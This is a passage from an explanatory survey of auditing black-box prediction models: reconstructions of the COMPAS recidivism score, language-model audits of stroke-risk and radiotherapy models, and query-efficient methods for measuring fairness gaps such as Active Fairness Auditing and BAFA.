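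The table shows how far the copies' scores were from the real ones, measured as root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones. A random forest combines many decision trees and is much harder to read than a single tree.

| System | Range of scores | Error of readable copy | Error of random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club loan ratings | 2–36 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
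| Chicago police score | 0–500 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| New York weapon rule | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The COMPAS copy is the least accurate relative to its score range. If scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, always guessing the average would give an error of about 2.9, so the copy would account for only about half of the variation. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low" and 5 to 7 "medium", so a two-point error can easily move a defendant from one label to the other.

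More records would not have fixed this. Tan and colleagues had fewer than 7,000 records with both scores and outcomes. Training on only 1,000 raised the error to 2.1, and adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcome lowered it to 1.98. The random forest, a more flexible model, didn't help either. They concluded that missing inputs were a bigger problem than too little data.

### What the curves showed

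The COMPAS copy and the outcome model agreed closely on how risk varied with the number of prior offences. The copy assigned more risk than the outcomes warranted to black defendants and to women, and less to white defendants and to men. It also predicted low risk at ages 18 and 19, where the outcome model predicted the highest risk. The evidence for those ages is limited because only 3% of the records were for people between 18 and 20.

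Lending Club was an online company that matched borrowers with individual lenders and published data on its loans. Tan and colleagues used loans from 2007 to 2011 that had ended. According to the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the American housing crisis, than for later ones. The copy of Lending Club's ratings showed a much smaller effect. The team tentatively suggests that the company updated its model cautiously and with a delay. Past records are useful here because querying a lender's current model would not reveal how an earlier version treated mortgages during the crisis.

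### The dispute over age and race

ProPublica calculated its best-known finding directly from the records, without building a copy of COMPAS. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Errors in the records could change these percentages. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an error in the data used to study re-arrest within two years. Many researchers have since reused that data to test fairness measures and audit algorithms. An error in the outcomes can distort a model that predicts outcomes, but it is less likely to affect a copy fitted only to the scores.

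ProPublica also tested whether black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar histories. It fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 cases to predict whether a score was medium or high. The inputs were race, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, re-arrest within two years, and three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge and has no prior offences or later arrest, the regression gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For a black man with the same history, it gives 25.9%. ProPublica's statement that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from the ratio of these two figures. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias and called the regression models misspecified, meaning that they had the wrong form.

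In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to work out part of the formula itself. Northpointe's user guide gives the violent-crime score as a weighted sum of five terms: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and education and work. The last three combine the answers to 26 questions. They could reconstruct 11 of these answers from public records, but none of the 12 about education and work.

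They dealt with the missing answers by looking only at the lowest scores. They assumed that each input adds a separate amount to the score and that only the two ages can lower it. A first-time arrestee with the least risky answer to every other question should then have the lowest possible score for someone of that age. If the file contains such a person at most ages, the bottom edge of a plot of scores against age shows what age contributes. The team drew this edge for COMPAS's general score using 100 people. They could not check these assumptions for questions whose answers they lacked.

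The edge was bent, not straight as it would be if the score depended on age as the guide describes. For the general score, each extra year of age lowered the raw score (which COMPAS later converts to a scale of 1 to 10) by 0.056 points up to about 33, by 0.033 points from there to about 50, and by 0.021 points after that. By this curve, a 25-year-old scores about 0.87 points more than a 45-year-old from age alone, but ProPublica's regression puts both in the same age band. The preprint *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) gives a median age of 27 for black defendants in Broward County and 33 for white defendants. Some of the effect of age could therefore have appeared in the regression as an effect of race.

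The researchers then subtracted the age curve and trained models to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as an input. In one pair of models, the error was 0.506 with race and 0.521 without it. They suggested that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history.

That small difference in error is weaker evidence than it looks. The error is based on squares, so a quarter-point gap between two equally large groups would produce the same change if group membership were unrelated to the other inputs. On the team's curve, being four or five years younger raises a young defendant's score by the same quarter of a point. Even a gap of that size would not prove that COMPAS uses race, because the missing answers about work and education could explain it.

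The shape of the age curve probably doesn't explain the whole racial gap either. Tan and colleagues let their age curve take almost any shape, and their copy still assigned black defendants more risk than the outcomes warranted. Rudin and colleagues object that this copy, too, was built without most of the questionnaire answers. If age is correlated with the missing answers, the copy's age curve will be wrong because it will include some of their effect.

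The two teams' results for teenagers show how much this can matter. Tan's copy predicts low risk at 18 and 19, while Rudin and colleagues' curve gives the youngest defendants the most points for age. Both results could come from the same scores. For example, most 18-year-olds have had little time to build up a history of drug use. If such a history raises scores but is missing from the file, the copy has to attribute 18-year-olds' lower scores to their age. A third reconstruction, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (2018) by the law professors Stevenson and Slobogin, attributed about 60% of the violent-crime score to age. According to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), Stevenson and Slobogin found that average scores fell sharply between 18 and 30.

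### The developer's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe answered the reconstruction in 2020, writing that the formula in the guide was "clearly informal" and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues quoted them at length in a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), and took this as a sign that COMPAS may transform age, as they had inferred. They added that a reader could hardly be blamed for taking a printed equation literally.

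Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with arrests, they saw a somewhat clearer link between the general score and criminal history. Their earlier finding that criminal history mattered little may therefore have come partly from counting charges. An auditor's records may cover every input but contain different values from the ones the system used.

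The two sides even disagreed about how many inputs COMPAS uses. Rudin and colleagues had written that it was based on up to 137 variables. *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant's 2018 reply to a different study, said that the risk assessment uses six and that most of the 137 are for assessing what help a defendant needs. In the rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violent-crime score uses at most 26 of the 137. The company may have arrived at six by counting each group of questions as one input.

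### When a copy matches for the wrong reasons

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read from the start, instead of explaining an unreadable model with a second one. Part of her objection is that the second model can match the first one's predictions while relying on different inputs. She and her co-authors applied this to COMPAS, arguing that an accurate copy that depends on race does not prove that COMPAS does.

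A score with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives two points to anyone with a prior arrest and ignores whether the person is unemployed. In the auditor's file, everyone with a prior arrest is unemployed and everyone else has a job. She fits the formula

score = a × (prior arrest) + b × (unemployed)

where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two inputs are equal in every record, so the file tells her only that a + b = 2. One copy could give two points for a prior arrest, another two points for unemployment, and a third one point for each. All three have 100% fidelity on the file, and a million more records like these would not separate them. The copies do differ if someone asks whether a defendant's score would fall if he found a job. The first predicts no change, the second a fall of two points and the third a fall of one.

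Real inputs are rarely perfectly correlated. Suppose 40 people in a file of 1,000 have both a prior arrest and a job, or neither. The copy based on unemployment is wrong about those 40, but its fidelity is still 96%. An auditor with complete records can look at the 40 and reject the copy. If the file has no column for prior arrests, she can't tell why the copy fails for these people, and unemployment is the best predictor she has. The COMPAS analysts were closer to this second position.

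If the auditor can choose her queries, she needs only one to find out how the score uses arrests and unemployment. She submits an invented defendant with a prior arrest and a job, and the answer is 2 if the score uses arrests, 0 if it uses unemployment and 1 if it weights them equally. This answers Rudin's objection for inputs the auditor can vary, though she still has to know that they exist.

The violent-crime score might take fairly few queries to model. According to the 2018 preprint, almost every questionnaire item has at most six possible values. If each answer adds a separate amount to the score, an auditor could start with one invented defendant and change one answer at a time, which would take at most 26 × 5 = 130 more queries. Trying every age from 18 to 70 would take another 52, and doing the same for age at first arrest would take 52 more. Including the first query, the total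 is 235, plus a few to check that each answer does add a separate amount. She would need the raw scores, because many of these changes would be too small to change the 1-to-10 score.

Northpointe says that every agency using its tools already has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues reply that the person being scored does not have this access. They describe Glenn Rodríguez, whom a parole board turned down after someone entered an error on his COMPAS form. He could not show that the error had affected his score, though a single query with the wrong answer corrected would have been enough.

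## Stroke-risk models audited by a language model through queries alone

The researchers who reconstructed COMPAS from court files could not choose whom to score and lacked many of the tool's inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested an auditor that had neither problem, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. Astra audited models that predict how stroke patients will fare. It had to write a surrogate for each model and list the model's faults. Liu and Yang had planted faults in most of the models so they could count how many Astra found.

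Earlier language models were poor at this kind of work. Schwettmann and colleagues built *FIND* (2023), a set of functions with known structure, to test how well automated methods, including language-model agents, could describe a function by querying it. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), Geng, Arumugam and colleagues gave OpenAI's older GPT-4o example inputs and outputs from hidden programs and equations. Its guesses at the rule stopped improving after about 10 examples, while standard statistical methods kept improving up to 100. GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries. Liu and Yang let Astra choose its queries and also run calculations on the answers.

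### The models and their planted flaws

The International Stroke Trial enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. Liu and Yang used 25 facts recorded about each patient on entry, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. They trained models on the 11,749 patients who joined before April 1995, some to predict death within six months and others to predict death or dependency. For each outcome they trained four kinds of model:

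- a logistic regression, with curves for age, blood pressure and the delay since the stroke
- an explainable boosting machine, much like the readable model that Tan and colleagues fitted to COMPAS scores, with terms for up to ten pairs of inputs
- gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees
- a small neural network.

This gave eight clean models. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each, for 32 models in all. Each model returned the log-odds of the predicted risk p, ln(p / (1 − p)). Subtracting 1 from the log-odds lowers a risk of 50% to 27%.

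Each flawed copy had one of three flaws. The first subtracted 1 from the log-odds of everyone who met two or three conditions, such as women who had lost part of their field of vision. These groups each contained between 6% and 13% of the training patients. The second reversed a known risk factor, so if drowsiness had raised a patient's log-odds by 1.1, it now lowered them by the same amount. The third added 1 to or subtracted 1 from the log-odds of everyone above an arbitrary cut-off, such as patients older than 69.

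### The audits and the judging rules

Astra audited each model three times in separate sessions. The prompt named the kind of model, defined all 25 inputs and described the three kinds of problem to look for, but it didn't mention that anyone had planted flaws. Liu and Yang wrote the judging rules before they trained any models and amended some of them before the first audit. A program then applied the rules. It counted a planted flaw as found in these cases:

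- For a group, Astra reported a drop of at least 0.5, and the patients in both the reported and the real group made up at least half of those in either.
- For a reversal, Astra named the factor.
- For a step, Astra named the right input and direction and placed the cut-off within 10% of the input's range.

The program also checked every other problem that Astra reported. To pass, a reported group or step had to shift the model's log-odds by at least 0.25 on average. A factor reported as reversed had to have an average effect in the wrong direction, and the program could check this only for ten established risk factors.

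### How close the copies came

Liu and Yang measured each copy's fidelity by R-squared (R²), the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the copy reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ(M(x) − S(x))² / Σ(M(x) − m)²

Here M(x) is the model's log-odds for a patient, S(x) is the copy's, and m is the average of M(x). A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy that gives every patient the average scores 0. The sums run over 7,686 patients who joined the trial later. An analyst also fitted a simpler formula to each model's outputs for the 11,749 training patients. Astra's copies scored 0.976 on average, and the analyst's scored 0.959.

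| Kind of model | R², Astra | R², analyst | Astra's average error in log-odds | Problems Astra reported per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 4.1 |

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that outsiders could only roughly copy models built from many trees, but Astra's copies missed only 2.3% of the variation in the boosted trees. The neural networks were the hardest to copy. An error of 0.269 turns a risk of 50% into 57% or 43%, so if a hospital treated only patients above a certain risk, the copy would misclassify some patients near that threshold.

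A copy can also score well while missing the flaw an auditor is looking for. One of the boosting machines underestimated the risk for the roughly 6% of patients who had taken aspirin and had a visible infarct (dead tissue) on their brain scan. The analyst's formula had no term for that combination, yet its R² was at least 0.950 on every boosting machine. An auditor therefore still has to search for flaws directly, even when R² is high.

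### Whether 128 terms explain anything

Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analyst's formula. About 25 of the 128 were products of two inputs. To see how one of these surrogates treats age, a reader may have to add together a basic age term, several terms that apply only above certain ages, and others that depend on the patient's symptoms.

People struggle with models like this. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018), 3,800 participants were better at predicting a model's output when they could see its workings and it had few inputs. Seeing the workings also made them worse at noticing large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) instead defines a model as readable if a language model can answer numerical questions about it from its printed form.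 A 128-term formula might pass that test, but the human auditor would then rely on the language model's reading.

The formula is probably too long to serve as an explanation for a doctor, but anyone can use it to calculate a prediction for any patient and compare that with the real model's prediction. An auditor who wants a readable explanation could ask for fewer terms and accept lower fidelity.

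### Flaws found and false alarms

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models. All three failures were on the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. That effect was the smallest they reversed, at 0.29 log-odds, and the next smallest was 0.44. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24, and the 95% interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%.

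One flaw that Astra found, a reversal of the effect of unconsciousness, changed the prediction for only 1% of patients. An auditor who can write her own inputs can make any invented patient unconscious, so the rarity of the condition doesn't stop her from testing it.

Astra also reported many other problems. The program could check 1,089 of Astra's reports, and 655 (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. When they reviewed the failures, they found that in 412 cases the model did what Astra had reported, but the effect was below the 0.25 threshold. In another 79, the model did so for at least 5% of patients, but not on average. They could not find what the remaining 164 reports (15% of all checkable reports) described. Most reports concerned steps, which are common in boosting machines and boosted trees because both are built from small steps.

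The audits of clean models are more worrying for someone deciding whether a model is fit to use. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of those 24 audits. On flawed models it nearly always put the planted flaw first, but in 11 of the clean-model audits Liu and Yang could not find the first problem listed when they checked the model. These problems may have existed only for the kind of patient Astra had made up, or not at all. An auditor therefore can't tell from the list alone whether a model is seriously flawed, and has to use more queries to check each item.

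Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to search for flaws through queries. It found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. But Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, gave the program the list of established risk factors, and had it measure problems the same way the check did. An auditor who knows what kind of flaw she is looking for may therefore not need a language model. Astra's prompt named the same three kinds, so it is still unclear how well Astra would do with a kind that nobody had described to it.

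The audits also show that an accurate description of a model can be wrong about patients. Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models that went beyond established risk factors, and only 11% of them held in the later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Much of what Astra found was noise the models had learned from their training data. A faithful copy of a model includes this noise, so a doctor should not treat the relationships in it as medical discoveries.

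### Calls are not queries

An audit took a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls. Each call ran code that could send the model an array of invented patients. Each patient is one row and counts as one query, so 12 calls could include many thousands of queries. Liu and Yang do not report how many rows the model scored, but they say they have put every tool call in a public repository, so a reader could perhaps work out the number from there.

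The size of the surrogates gives a rough lower limit on the number of queries. Solving for 128 terms and a constant, with the method Tramèr and colleagues used to find the weights of logistic regressions, takes at least 129. The actual number could be in the millions, because the tool allowed each call to run for up to a minute, long enough for a small model to score a very large array.

An auditor can estimate the cost of a particular search herself. Suppose she wants to find any pair of conditions that a model treats differently in combination. She treats each of the 25 inputs as a condition that is present or absent, such as "over 80". She scores one patient with no conditions, 25 patients with one condition each, and 300 patients with one of each possible pair. For each pair she calculates

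f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

where f is the model's log-odds. The result is 0 if the model simply adds the two effects together, and −1 if it does so apart from a planted drop of 1.

This search takes 326 queries. Two of the eight planted groups depended on three conditions, and testing every set of three would take another 2,300 queries. All 2,626 would fit in one call in Liu and Yang's tool. At 150 queries every three hours, the pace Wang and colleagues kept to on chat products, the same queries would take more than two days. An auditor would probably need more queries in practice, because real models contain interactions of their own that vary from patient to patient.

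Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, counted queries. They trained small networks with eight inputs to decide whether a radiotherapy request could go to automated planning or needed a specialist. The auditor, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5, had the four rules the networks were supposed to follow. In the black-box tests, it could send three batches of 50 requests and see the scores and decisions.

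Each of these audits took 117 to 150 queries. Claude found the flaw in all four networks that ignored a rule and in one with a shifted threshold, and it correctly cleared a network with no flaw. It found the flaw in only one of the three networks with hidden exceptions. Those three had learned to approve some requests they should have escalated when the volume to be irradiated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, which is about 1% of the full range of 80 to 400. An auditor who suspected a gap that narrow could search the whole range with about 80 queries, one every 4 cubic centimetres, but would first have to guess which input to vary and how to set the others.

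These audits needed few queries partly because Claude knew the intended rules and only had to look for departures from them, rather than build a copy of each network. Nusrat and Nusrat also ran about 400,000 test requests through each network and compared the decisions with the rules. This comparison distinguished every flawed network, including those with hidden exceptions, from every healthy one.

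### Whether seeing the weights helped

Liu and Yang repeated the audits of the two clean neural networks, this time giving Astra access to the weights. The average R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this comparison does not test whether weights help an auditor find flaws.

Liu and Yang's companion study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), gives some evidence on that. They trained networks of up to 38,401 weights on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. The training data for one network under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified that group in all six audits in which it could run code, three with the weights and three without. When it could run code, it also recovered every relationship planted in the other networks, with or without the weights. When it had to read the weights as text without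 running code, it became unreliable on networks of about 3,500 weights. These audits took 7 to 15 tool calls each, and the number of rows is again unknown.

Liu and Yang conclude that a vendor would not have to disclose its model's weights for this kind of audit. That seems right for small models that an auditor can query without limit, though researchers dispute how far it extends to larger systems. One of the main advantages of having the weights is being able to run the model without limit, and the tool let Astra do that in both conditions.

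### Conditions an outside auditor may not have

Several features of the stroke study made the audits easier than most outside audits would be:

- **Scores.** Astra received log-odds for every invented patient, not just "high risk" or "low risk".
- **Unlimited queries.** Apart from the time allowed for each call, nothing restricted how many patients Astra could score.
- **Known inputs.** The prompt listed every input and its units, and the models accepted any combination.
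- **Large flaws.** Most of the planted flaws changed the affected patients' log-odds by 1 or more.
- **Honest answers.** The models treated Astra's queries like any others, whereas a company could have its system answer auditors differently.

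## Measuring unfairness without copying the model

An auditor who suspects a lender of discrimination may want only the *demographic parity gap*, which is the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions. If a lender approves 60% of men and 52% of women, the gap is 0.08, or 8 percentage points. For a rule h and a group attribute A, the gap is

μ(h) = Pr[h(x) = approve | A = 1] − Pr[h(x) = approve | A = 0]

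A gap doesn't prove that the lender treats equally qualified people differently, since the groups may differ in income or debt. But some regulators check a similar measure. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender above would pass, at 87%.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study how many queries an auditor needs to measure this gap when the system returns only its decisions, and whether she has to learn the system's rule to do so. They assume she already has plenty of realistic applicants from both groups and needs only the system's decisions on them. She also knows what family of rules the system's rule belongs to, such as linear rules.

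### Sampling at random

In the simplest method, the auditor picks applicants at random from each group, queries the system about them, and subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's. The number of queries she needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error she will accept. It doesn't depend on the family of rules, so it is the same for a logistic regression as for a language model.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number that is safe whatever the approval rates are. With n random queries, the chance that a measured rate is off by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). To get the gap within 0.02 with 95% confidence, the auditor can allow each group's rate an error of 0.01 and a 2.5% chance of failure. She then needs

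n = ln(2 / 0.025) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 21,900

queries in each group, or 43,800 in total. This is a cautious figure. The normal approximation that pollsters use gives about 4,800 per group if both approval rates are near 50%, and fewer if they are near 0% or 100%. With either formula, halving the error takes four times as many queries.

The auditor could instead define the gap on a fixed file of applicants, as *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) does, and query everyone in the file. She would then have to show that the applicants in the file resemble the people who actually apply.

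### Learning a linear rule instead

If the rule is linear with d inputs and the inputs are distributed favourably, an auditor who chooses her queries may need only about d × ln(1/ε) of them. With 20 inputs and an error ε of 0.02, that is 20 × ln(50) ≈ 78. This expression leaves out constants, which matter. Yan and Zhang give a complete procedure for one case, in which the inputs in each group follow a normal distribution with known averages and correlations. The auditor must also be able to submit any numbers, including unrealistic ones.

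The procedure starts from a group's average applicant and changes one input at a time, halving the range until it finds where the decision flips. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 (the auditor can rescale them if not). If the decision flips at distances m₁, m₂ and so on, the distance from the average applicant to the decision boundary is

r = 1 / √(1/m₁² + 1/m₂² + …)

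and the normal curve gives the share of the group on the far side.

The rule from the section on prediction services approves an applicant when z = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 is above zero. For a group whose average applicant is at (0, 0), changing one feature at a time flips the decision at x₁ = 0.5 or x₂ = 2, so r = 0.485. The rule refuses the average applicant but approves the 31% of the group who lie beyond the boundary. For a second group centred on (−0.5, 0), the distances are 1 and 4, so r = 0.970 and the rule approves 17%. The gap in approval rates is about 15 percentage points.

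With 20 inputs and an error of 0.02, this procedure takes up to 581 queries per group. The halvings use most of them, about 25 for each input, because the search has to start from a very wide range. The table compares the totals for both groups.

| Target error | Random sampling, Hoeffding | Random sampling, normal approximation | Learning a linear rule with 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 43,800 | 9,600 | 1,160 |
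| 0.05 | 7,000 | 1,540 | 1,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,750 | 380 | 1,000 |

Copying the model can therefore take fewer queries than random sampling to get a single figure, when the rule is simple with few inputs and the auditor wants a precise answer. Copying takes even fewer queries if the system returns exact scores, because 21 are enough to solve for a linear rule with 20 inputs. Random sampling is better when a rough figure will do, and the auditor doesn't have to know what kind of model she is auditing.

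Yan and Zhang prove that, for complicated models, no method can do much better than random sampling in the worst case. A model family's VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of decisions. The result applies when this dimension is much larger than 1/ε², which is 2,500 for an error of 0.02. A particular neural network and population of applicants may still be easier to audit than this worst case.

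An auditor who has a copy can estimate the gap from it, but she needs high fidelity to trust the result. If the copy disagrees with the system on a share α of applicants, and the smaller group makes up a share p of applicants, the copy's gap can be wrong by as much as α/p. When the smaller group is 20% of applicants, a copy with 99% fidelity could be wrong by 0.05, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.02 takes 99.6% fidelity. The best image-classifier copies that Jagielski and colleagues trained reached 97.6%, which would leave the gap uncertain by up to 0.12. The real error may be much smaller if mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but the auditor can't assume that they do.

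### Stopping before the rule is known

The *version space* is the set of candidate rules consistent with every answer so far. Someone who wants to copy the model keeps querying until the remaining candidates are almost identical. Yan and Zhang's auditor stops earlier, once they all have nearly the same gap.

Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a cut-off, and the auditor knows the cut-off is one of eight values. She can use data on incomes in the two groups to work out the gap in approval rates at each value.

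| Cut-off ($ thousand) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (percentage points) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 5 |

She wants to estimate the gap to within 2 points. She first submits an applicant earning $55,000, and the lender approves, so the cut-off is at most $50,000. She then submits one earning $35,000, and the lender refuses, so the cut-off must be $40,000 or $50,000, which makes the gap 7 or 11 points. She reports 9, which is within 2 points of both. She would need a third query to find the exact cut-off, but she already has the precision she wanted for the gap.

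To choose each query, Yan and Zhang treat the audit as a game against an opponent who always gives the least helpful answer. For a version space V, the number of queries still needed is

Cost(V) = 0, if the gaps in V differ by at most 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V after answer y to query x), otherwise

For every possible query x, the auditor works out which answer y would leave her with more work. She then picks the query that leaves the least work in that worst case. In the example, Cost is 2 at the start. No method that avoids random choices can guarantee fewer queries.

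For a realistic family of rules, however, nobody can calculate Cost in a reasonable time, and Yan and Zhang show that even approximating it is intractable under standard assumptions. They therefore offer a more practical algorithm:

1. A learning program proposes a rule based on the answers so far.
2. The algorithm picks a set of inputs such that all rules agreeing with the proposal on those inputs have nearly the same gap.
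3. The auditor queries the system on these inputs. If the answers match the proposal, she stops and reports the gap. If any answer differs, the program uses it to propose another rule.

The number of queries can exceed the optimum by a factor that depends on how many wrong rules the program proposes and on the logarithms of the number of candidate rules and the number of possible inputs.

Yan and Zhang tried the algorithm on logistic regressions they trained on the COMPAS records and on data about school pupils, with budgets of 20 to 120 queries. At every budget, it left a narrower range of possible gaps than random sampling or a standard method of learning the rule. Its advantage in average error was less clear. The better of the two methods that choose their queries usually beat random sampling, but which one was better varied with the budget.

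### If the lender changes its model after the audit

The narrow range matters because a company can pass an audit and then replace its model. If the new model belongs to the family that the auditor considered and gives the same answers to all her queries, it was in the version space when she stopped. Her figure is therefore within ε of the new model's gap too. Yan and Zhang call an audit with this property *manipulation-proof*.

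Random sampling doesn't offer this protection. Suppose group A has 5,000 applicants, and the family contains every model that refuses everyone in group B, however it treats group A. The lender starts by refusing everyone. The auditor queries a random 2,500 members of group A and correctly reports a gap of zero. The lender then switches to a model that approves the other 2,500. The gap is now 50 percentage points, but the new model answers every query in the audit as the old one did.

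This example, adapted from Yan and Zhang's, also shows how many queries the guarantee can require. To keep the error within 0.02 after any such switch, the auditor could leave out at most 4% of group A, so she would have to query 4,800 of the 5,000 people. If the group had a million people, she would have to query 960,000, although the random sample she needs to measure the original model's gap would stay the same size. The guarantee is practical only if the family of rules is too simple to single out individual applicants.

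It also stops applying if the lender switches to a different model family, for example by replacing a logistic regression with a neural network. Ordinary retraining is likely to have the same effect, because it will probably change some of the audited answers. The auditor could detect such changes by resending the same queries, but she would need a new audit to find the new gap. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies how to audit the same kind of gap when the owner later updates the model.

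### Bounding the gap of a language model

Yan and Zhang's method requires a list of candidate rules, which nobody can write for a large language model. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) replaced the list with small language models that the auditor trains. They call the method BAFA, for Bounded Active Fairness Auditor.

BAFA measures a different kind of gap from demographic parity. Take one toxic comment and one harmless comment at random, both about the same group of people. The system's *AUC* for that group is the chance that it gives the toxic comment the higher score. If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about white people and 0.76 for comments about black people, the gap is 0.14, and the system is worse at recognising abuse in comments about black people. The audit has these steps:

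1. The auditor collects a pool of texts, with the group and the correct label for each, and queries the system on a few texts from every combination of group and label.
2. She trains two surrogates based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Both have to match the system's score to within 0.01 on every text queried so far. Within that limit, she trains one to make the gap as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
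3. She calculates both surrogates' gaps on the pool. These are her upper and lower bounds, and the midpoint is her estimate.
4. She finds the texts on which the two surrogates' scores differ most, queries the system on 16 of them, and returns to step 2. Weights keep the mix of groups and labels close to that of the whole pool.

Hartmann and colleagues tested the method on two systems, each with a pool of about 50,000 texts. One was a hate-speech detector that they had made unfair by corrupting its training labels, mostly for comments about black people. Its gap was about 0.14. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which took short biographies and output its confidence that each person was a professor. The gap between men and women was only 0.02 to 0.045.

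The table shows how many queries each method needed to bring its average error over 20 runs below the target. Stratified sampling draws texts at random within each group, and the method in the middle column combines this sampling with BAFA's two surrogates.

| System | Target error | BAFA | Surrogates with sampled queries | Stratified sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
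| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini on biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini on biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

On the hate-speech detector, BAFA needed 144 queries at the stricter target, while stratified sampling needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. Most of the reduction came from the bounding surrogates, which lowered the number to 457 even with sampled queries. Choosing the queries accounted for the rest. The reductions were smaller at the looser target and on GPT-4.1-mini, where BAFA needed 148 queries and stratified sampling needed 212.

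The biography results are also less useful than they look, because the gap is so small. If the true gap is 0.02, an auditor with an error of 0.02 might report no gap. An auditor who reported a gap of zero without sending any queries would be wrong by at most 0.045, which meets the looser target of 0.05.

Counting queries this way also requires knowing the true gap, which Hartmann and colleagues calculated from the whole pool. A real auditor would see only her upper and lower bounds. In runs the team used to tune the method, the bounds were 0.16 to 0.18 apart on average at the end, while the average error of the midpoint was 0.02 to 0.06. An auditor who waited until her bounds were close enough to confirm an error of 0.02 or less would therefore have used far more than 144 queries.

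The bounds also sometimes missed the true gap. They contained it in 95% of the rounds on the hate-speech detector, but in only 33% on GPT-4.1-mini, or 37% with a variant that chose queries differently. The misses were small, about 0.01 on average. The bounds probably did worse on GPT-4.1-mini because BERT resembles it much less than it resembles the hate-speech detector, which is itself a version of BERT. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the bounds as a guarantee when the surrogate and the audited system are this different. An outside auditor of a commercial language model will usually face such a difference.

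Even so, the study gives good evidence that estimating a single figure can take fewer queries than copying the model. Hartmann and colleagues separately trained a BERT model to imitate the hate-speech detector and used this copy to estimate the gap. The copy often got the direction of the gap right early on, but its estimate of the size wasn't reliable until about 500 to 750 queries. BAFA's estimate was within 0.02, on average, after 144 queries.

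BAFA saves queries but requires other resources. The auditor needs correct labels for her pool, so someone has to decide which comments are toxic. Measuring a demographic parity gap doesn't require labels, because it depends only on the system's decisions. She also needs a powerful graphics processor for several hours, as BAFA took between 17 and 40 seconds of computing per query. This computing time would hardly matter at one query every 72 seconds, the pace Wang and colleagues kept to on chat products. But with an interface that answers ten queries a second, stratified sampling would complete 5,956 queries in ten minutes, while BAFA would take about an hour and a half to complete 144.

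### Asking only for comparisons

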